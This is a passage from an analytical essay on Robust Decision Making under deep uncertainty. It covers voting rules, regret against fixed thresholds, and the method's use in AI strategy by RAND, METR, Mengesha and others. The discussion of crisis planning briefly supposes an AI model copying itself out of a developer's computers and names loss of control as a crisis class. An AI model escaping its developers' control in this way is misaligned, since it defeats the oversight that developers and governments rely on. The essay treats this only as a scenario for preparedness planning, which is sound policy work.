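Plurality voting has the well-known flaw that similar options can split the vote and lose. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine an electorate choosing a climate policy, in which 60 per cent favour a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent favour a tax alone. The mix wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mix, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly, the tax wins by 40 per cent to 30 and 30, though nobody has changed their mind about it. Under approval voting, most people who like one version of the mix would vote for both, and the tax would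 lose.

Vote-splitting is an even greater danger for policy analysts, because they decide what counts as a separate option. They can divide almost any policy into dozens of slightly different versions, and the policy could then lose under the domain criterion just because it was divided.

This argument shows that approval voting beats plurality voting, not that it beats every alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to their defence, since other voting methods don't need a threshold for "good enough". Approval voting also discards information. If the pass mark is 50, a committee member who expects 49 from one strategy and 0 from another rejects both. Averaging the members' expected values would keep that information, but if the weights add up to one, it is the same as maximising expected value using a weighted average of their probabilities. To reject averaging,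 a defender of robust satisficing has to explain why the weights are good enough for counting members but not for averaging their estimates.

### A fixed threshold or a limit on regret

Approval voting avoids the problem only if a voter's approval of one candidate does not depend on which other candidates are running. RDM studies usually define success by regret, which depends on the other strategies. Suppose we add a strategy D to the example, with payoffs of 110 and 100 in the first two futures and 0 in the others. Each cell shows the payoff, with the new regret in brackets.

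| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Passes before D (regret at most 25) | Passes after D (regret at most 25) | Passes with payoff at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (10) | 90 (10) | 60 (5) | 0 (70) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 80 (30) | 70 (30) | 60 (5) | 50 (20) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 40 (70) | 45 (55) | 65 (0) | 70 (0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 110 (0) | 100 (0) | 0 (65) | 0 (70) | n/a | 2 | 2 |

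D does not win, but its high payoffs in Futures 1 and 2 raise B's regret there from 20 to 30, which makes A the winner. With a fixed threshold of 50, B wins with or without D. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. It satisfies the condition economists call Sen's alpha, which requires that an option that wins from a long list also win from any shorter list that includes it.

The problem can easily arise in practice, because RDM's users keep adding strategies as they learn. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a Californian water study with 24 strategies, in which the main plan counted as failing whenever some rival beat it on cost by more than a set amount. Scenario discovery reduced those failures to two scenarios, one in which the plan built too much supply and one in which it built too little. Helgeson points out that when a study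 defines failure by regret, changing the list of strategies can change which futures count as failures. Adding a 25th strategy could therefore have changed the scenarios, even with no new information about California's water.

In 2003, Lempert and colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". This is a real concern for an official who must answer for the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad give it much less weight than keeping irrelevant options from affecting the choice. They also argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if people discovered at the same moment that nothing could have prevented it. Yet every strategy would have zero regret in that future. Where avoiding catastrophe matters most, they want a standard that does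 not depend on which actions are available.

Their argument is convincing for disasters but weaker elsewhere. If every strategy scores below 50 in a harsh future, they all fail a fixed threshold of 50, and a result of 45 counts the same as a result of 5, whereas regret would show the difference. A small change in the threshold can also alter the ranking, as it can with the regret limit. If the client raises the threshold from 50 to 51, B fails in Future 4 and ties with A. Even with a fixed threshold, an analyst can still change the ranking by splitting futures. A sensible compromise is to set a fixed floor for unacceptable outcomes and use regret to compare the strategies that stay above it.

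### Whether RDM needs a rule for choosing

RDM's developers could answer that much of this misses their purpose. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to think about. Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) likewise presents it as a set of concepts, processes and tools for reaching better decisions. In a footnote, Mogensen and Thorstad thank Lempert for a related objection, that RDM studies sometimes compare several rules for choosing, so a focus on robust satisficing may be too narrow.

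Helgeson gives the fullest philosophical defence of this answer. Decision theorists usually start from a finished table of actions, states and consequences, but he argues that under deep uncertainty most of the difficulty lies in making the table. In one of his examples, analysts asked the managers of Boston's reservoirs what level of reliability they needed, settled on a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in full each year, and worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the system fall short. Climate scientists then had to judge only two states, "too dry" and "wet enough", instead of forecasting the region's climate in detail. The drawback is that a reliability of 90 per cent and one of 30 per cent count equally as failures.

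That is valuable, but the analysis still involves choosing a rule. Somebody has to define failure before scenario discovery can begin, and the definition determines what the decision makers see. Mogensen and Thorstad make the general point that anyone who designs a decision tool has to assume something about what a good decision is. Helgeson cites evidence from four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, where researchers searched for the best ways to balance hydropower, farm water and flood protection for Hanoi. Slightly different formulations of the problem produced significantly different lists of best options.

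Thorstad develops another defence in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. Philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. Someone may believe that the right acts maximise expected utility and still think that parents should act from love instead of calculating, because calculation would make them cold and their families distrustful. Thorstad argues that DMDU methods are decision procedures for institutions, and that they work as heuristics, or practical shortcuts. Their users ignore some information and draw only some of the available conclusions, but they also get guidance on building a model, looking for new options and deciding when to stop.

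On this view, London's flood planners could be right to use RDM even if Broome is right about what makes a decision good. Thorstad argues that a conventional probabilistic model good enough to match these methods would be enormously expensive under deep uncertainty, and that reputable consultants often refuse to build one. A more detailed model may even predict worse if its builders fit it too closely to sparse data. He also thinks the methods are especially suited to institutions, which have the staff and computers to run them, usually decide as a group, and often face high stakes. The view also helps with the objection about counting futures, since planners may use crude equal weights as a shortcut without believing the futures are equally likely.

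Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, disagrees with this classification. He argues that the robust design and contingency planning used by engineers and planners belong to a separate class of strategies, distinct from both probabilistic models and heuristics, that decision theorists have overlooked. He thinks decision theory could incorporate them through multi-objective optimisation, which would raise again the question of how to trade the objectives against one another.

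The case for RDM as a practical tool depends on whether it works. Thorstad argues partly that it suits the needs of institutions, but this is only indirect evidence. He and Mogensen observe in their joint paper that the tools are too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of decisions made with them. The experiments with users measured how people respond to the tools today. Evidence that older forecasting methods have failed does not favour RDM over its rivals, or over methods that nobody has invented yet. They add that if people knew which procedures lead to good results over a century, they would not be so deeply uncertain.

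Mogensen and Thorstad hoped to open a dialogue with DMDU researchers, but there is little sign of one in print. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists no works citing their paper, though it omits at least one, Thorstad's own paper on heuristics.

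## How longtermists and AI strategists have used the approach

Some people who plan for advanced AI have taken little more from DMDU than the phrase "deep uncertainty". Others have adopted planning habits, such as preferring steps that help in many futures and deciding in advance what would make them change course. The full method also requires a model, an ensemble and a search for the futures in which each strategy fails. No one, including Lempert, Popper and Bankes, appears to have published a study of AI policy that does all this.

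### The 2020 debate on the EA Forum

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of its supporters belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. In 2020 they argued about DMDU on the movement's online forum, under a post called *How to think about an uncertain future*.

According to the post, expected value calculations work well for comparing health charities, where there is good evidence, but longtermists had gone on using them where there was hardly any. RAND, by contrast, had moved from prediction towards DMDU, and after the 2008 financial crisis risk managers in banks had mostly stopped ranking risks by likelihood. The post reports that these managers now assume any risk on the list could happen and describe the worst case twice, once with no precautions and once with the planned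 ones. The second description shows the directors how much damage they are still accepting.

The author objected to calculating expected value from guesses because doing so makes people overconfident and leads them to neglect dangers nobody has named. The author did not deny that the best action might be the one with the highest true expected value. The author also thought longtermists planned too little for a changing world. Some had seemed surprised that the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* fitted poorly with the machine learning systems of five years later.

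Several readers doubted that longtermists made decisions this way. One pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, had explicitly argued against relying on such calculations. Another found examples of both. The author conceded that the charge was based on "vague experience".

A more useful disagreement concerned an Open Philanthropy study of whether economic growth could become explosive this century. The author saw little use in it. A commenter replied that if the study had found explosive growth very unlikely, transformative AI would have been unlikely too, and the funder should have moved money to other causes such as biosecurity. That is a good defence of this particular forecast, because one possible result would have changed the budget. Another commenter recalled that forecasters working with the psychologist Philip Tetlock had beaten analysts from US military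 and intelligence agencies.

Someone also asked for evidence that the US military managed risk well. The author answered that the practice of a large, established group deserves some trust even before anyone has tested it. This is a fair reason to study DMDU but a weak reason to adopt it.

Mogensen joined the discussion while he and Thorstad were writing their paper, and raised the paper's two main worries, about hidden probabilities and about satisficing. The author was not worried by the first, because any way of choosing implies some probabilities, and RDM at least stops speculative estimates from determining the plan. On the second, the author drew an analogy with engineers, who build a lift to carry many times its expected load, which also protects against failures they did not think of.

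The analogy suits dangers that all push in the same direction, as extra weight does on a cable, but longtermists often face choices in which a precaution against one bad outcome makes another more likely. One commenter did not consider it robustly good to reduce the risk of human extinction, because a surviving humanity might spread suffering through space. He suggested calling an intervention robustly positive only if its expected value is positive on every plausible worldview, which he admitted was a high bar. If disagreements about value count as part of the uncertainty, as they do in RAND's definition, very few longtermist projects may meet that standard.

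### Forecasts as scenarios

RAND researchers have since applied the planning habits to AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The forecasts vary widely with the definition. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

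Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. Some preparations, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are worth making on any timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements, however, make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not.

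They also set out the case for and against preparing early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare and AGI arrives in 2050, they will only have hired experts and built monitoring systems sooner than they needed to. The case against is that premature regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and there is no way to count the inventions lost as a result. People can also use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

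Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should look for robust actions. This advice is enough for easy cases, but it helps less with a measure like compulsory licensing for AI developers, which might prevent a disaster in one future and hold back useful research in another. An RDM analyst would look for the conditions that separate the two futures. Sarma and colleagues reviewed published forecasts and did not model any strategies, so they adopted RDM's language and planning habits but not its full method.

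They do propose concrete triggers for rethinking a plan. Governments should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a quantity relevant to the first trigger, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues cite a horizon of nearly five hours for a model METR evaluated in December 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

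If "multiweek" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, models have not reached the trigger. Going from 27 hours to 80 takes about 1.6 doublings, so on METR's trend they would reach it in five to six months, around May 2027. But people could easily disagree about the date. A model with an 80-hour horizon still fails half of its two-week tasks, and a manager might want it to succeed nine times in ten. The tasks behind the 27-hour figure have checkable answers, whereas clients on real projects often change their minds about what they want. METR also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the evidence may be least clear just as models approach the trigger.

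The second trigger is harder to check. "Half of AI research" could mean half of the hours, the tasks or the useful discoveries. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading developers can track it best, and that outsiders would have to rely on much weaker indirect signs.

Neither trigger comes with a prepared response. In their chapter on strategy, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires", because AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. They also doubt that anyone can work out the right response in advance. In an adaptive strategy, however, planners choose both the signal and the response in advance. Sarma and colleagues' caution is reasonable, but it could delay a government's response considerably. If officials began a six-month review on the day models reached an 80-hour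 horizon, the horizon would have roughly tripled by the time they finished.

### Plans for when prevention fails

AI developers publish their own triggers in safety policies, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each requires. Mengesha (2026) objects in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on prevention and leave open how companies and governments would act together if it failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself further. The developer, the cloud provider and the government might then each wait to see what the others did.

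He presents RDM as the alternative to relying on contested forecasts, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for these scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. To discourage empty promises, it could require organisations to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when triggered.

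Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation. Players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe, and when they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed. He thinks AI companies face a similar problem, because each is unsure where the danger lies and how the others will respond. Seeing one another's plans would make them less unsure about each other's responses, even if they still did not know where the danger lies. It would not remove the incentive to let competitors pay for safety, and he accepts that organisations might file impressive plans they do not intend to carry out.

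Competition has already weakened some of the commitments he describes. He writes that the companies' policies firmly commit them to halt or withhold deployment when the required safeguards are missing, and for Anthropic he cites its 2023 policy. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), version 3.0 of that policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals. A registry would therefore have to record promises that depend on one another, and two companies could each wait for the other to go first.

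The registry uses RDM's planning habits without its calculations. Mengesha and colleagues went further and built a grid, with AI crises along one side and government capabilities along the other. The crises fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. They tried to make the scenarios as varied as possible rather than pick the most likely ones. As an example of too little variety, they cited a set of 15 American national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

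The full grid has 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each pair, raters ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. So far the team has rated only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as an illustration.

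Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priority-setting rules the team tried. The main exception was a rule that counted a capability only in scenarios where it could change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. A government's first priorities would therefore depend on whether it wants capabilities that are broadly useful or decisive.

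The team's "no-regret" rule only counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. It does not calculate regret in RDM's sense. Rating capabilities one at a time is also a problem, because in some loss-of-control scenarios the response needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and the lack of any one could make the response fail. A government that bought only the three highest-scoring capabilities might be no safer in those scenarios than if it had bought none. For this reason, an RDM study would test whole packages of capabilities.

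Mengesha and colleagues give their scenarios no weights, but they also acknowledge that when futures are counted this way, the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. Their grid resembles the table of strategies and futures at the centre of RDM. Their work still belongs with the planning habits, because it uses raters' judgements instead of a model and doesn't search for the conditions under which a plan fails.

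Policymakers have received similar advice under the heading of resilience. In December 2026 the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* described a short guide by three researchers, written with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Officials may know, for instance, that AI can help with certain cyberattacks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks there will be. The guide recommends that they reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to adapt, instead of concentrating on predictions to find the best response. These are also planning habits, which can help an official identify what kind of measure to look for, but the official would still need a way to decide which vulnerability to pay to reduce first.

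### What the full method would require

Supporters of the full method have sketched how it could be applied to AI. Analysts would build an agent-based model, in which simulated governments, companies, campaign groups and users follow their own rules and react to one another. An algorithm would search for packages of policies that perform well in the futures where things go badly, and the analysts would retest those packages in tens of thousands of other futures. The sketches suggest policy levers and uncertainties to include, but they don't give the equations, where most of the disagreement about AI would show up.

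A worked example makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a government must decide how much to spend now on protecting AI developers from spies and criminals who want to steal their models. In XLRM form, the decision might look like this:

| Part | In this decision |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | How soon a stolen model could do serious harm; how skilled the thieves are; how quickly models that anyone can download catch up |
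| L, levers | Grants for secure data centres, staff vetting, practice break-ins and binding security standards, each at several levels of spending |
| R, relationships | How spending changes the chance of a theft; how a theft changes the competition between companies and between states |
| M, measures | Public cost, harm from stolen models, delay to useful products |

The first difficulty is with the relationships. RAND's analysts could give the Californian water agency a model of rainfall, aquifers and pipes that its managers recognised, but there is no accepted model of how a theft would affect the race to build AI. One analyst might assume that it would let a hostile state keep up for years, and another that the stolen AI would be out of date within months. RDM allows both assumptions, since analysts can run several models and compare the results. But if the spending helps in some models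 and not in others, the results will mainly reflect which models the team chose.

Rivals are a separate problem because they respond to a planner's choices. Building a reservoir does not change how much rain falls, but thieves may adapt to better security. A security programme might cost £2 billion and cut the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points if the thieves carried on as before. If a theft would do £50 billion of harm, the expected saving is £10 billion. But if the thieves try harder or attack a less protected developer, and this cancels 90 per cent of the benefit, the expected saving falls to £1 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

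The analysts therefore have to move the thieves' behaviour from the list of outside uncertainties into the relationships, as a rule or as several competing rules. They can still find that, with these invented figures, the programme pays for itself unless the thieves' reaction cancels more than 80 per cent of its benefit. Intelligence officials might have a view on whether it would. If a theft would do £500 billion of harm, the break-even point rises to 98 per cent, so an official who expected that much harm could support the programme while quite unsure how the thieves would react.

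The third strain is that AI may advance faster than a government can respond. The water agency could wait five years between reviews of its plan. On METR's trend, the time horizon of AI models would grow about tenfold between one annual budget and the next. A secure data centre takes much longer than a year to plan and build, so if the government waits for a trigger before it starts, the theft may happen before the protection is ready. It would have to begin the slow work now, such as finding sites, training vetting staff and passing any laws it needs, and leave for later only what it can do in weeks. This is still an adaptive strategy, but the government would spend more of the money before knowing whether it was necessary.

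### When most forecasts are wrong in the same direction

The case for robust planning depends partly on how badly people forecast. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most, and had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

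These results can be read as support for robust planning. Averaging forecasts helps when their errors cancel out, but here most of the errors were in the same direction. A government that had planned around the consensus would have prepared for much slower progress than occurred, even if it had consulted several groups. The superforecasters' poor results also weaken the defence of forecasting from the 2020 debate, since Tetlock's work had made such forecasters famous. Sarma and colleagues had warned that success in forecasting short, well-defined questions does not guarantee success in forecasting the arrival of AGI.

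The other reading favours better forecasting. People can correct an error that has a consistent direction. The groups also differed, and a government that had given more weight to AI experts than to superforecasters would have been closer to the truth. Todd could find the mistake only because people had written down predictions that he could score. Unweighted scenarios can't be shown to be wrong in this way, so the people who write them have less chance to learn from them.

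The second reading seems stronger for questions that will have an answer within a year or two, and a government can use those answers to update its longer plans. Robust planning has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the ranges for the ensemble. If an analyst had started from Todd's 32 per cent and allowed 20 points on either side, no future in the ensemble would have had a score above 52 per cent. The real score was 42 points higher than that, so the analyst would not have tested any strategy against a future like the one that happened.
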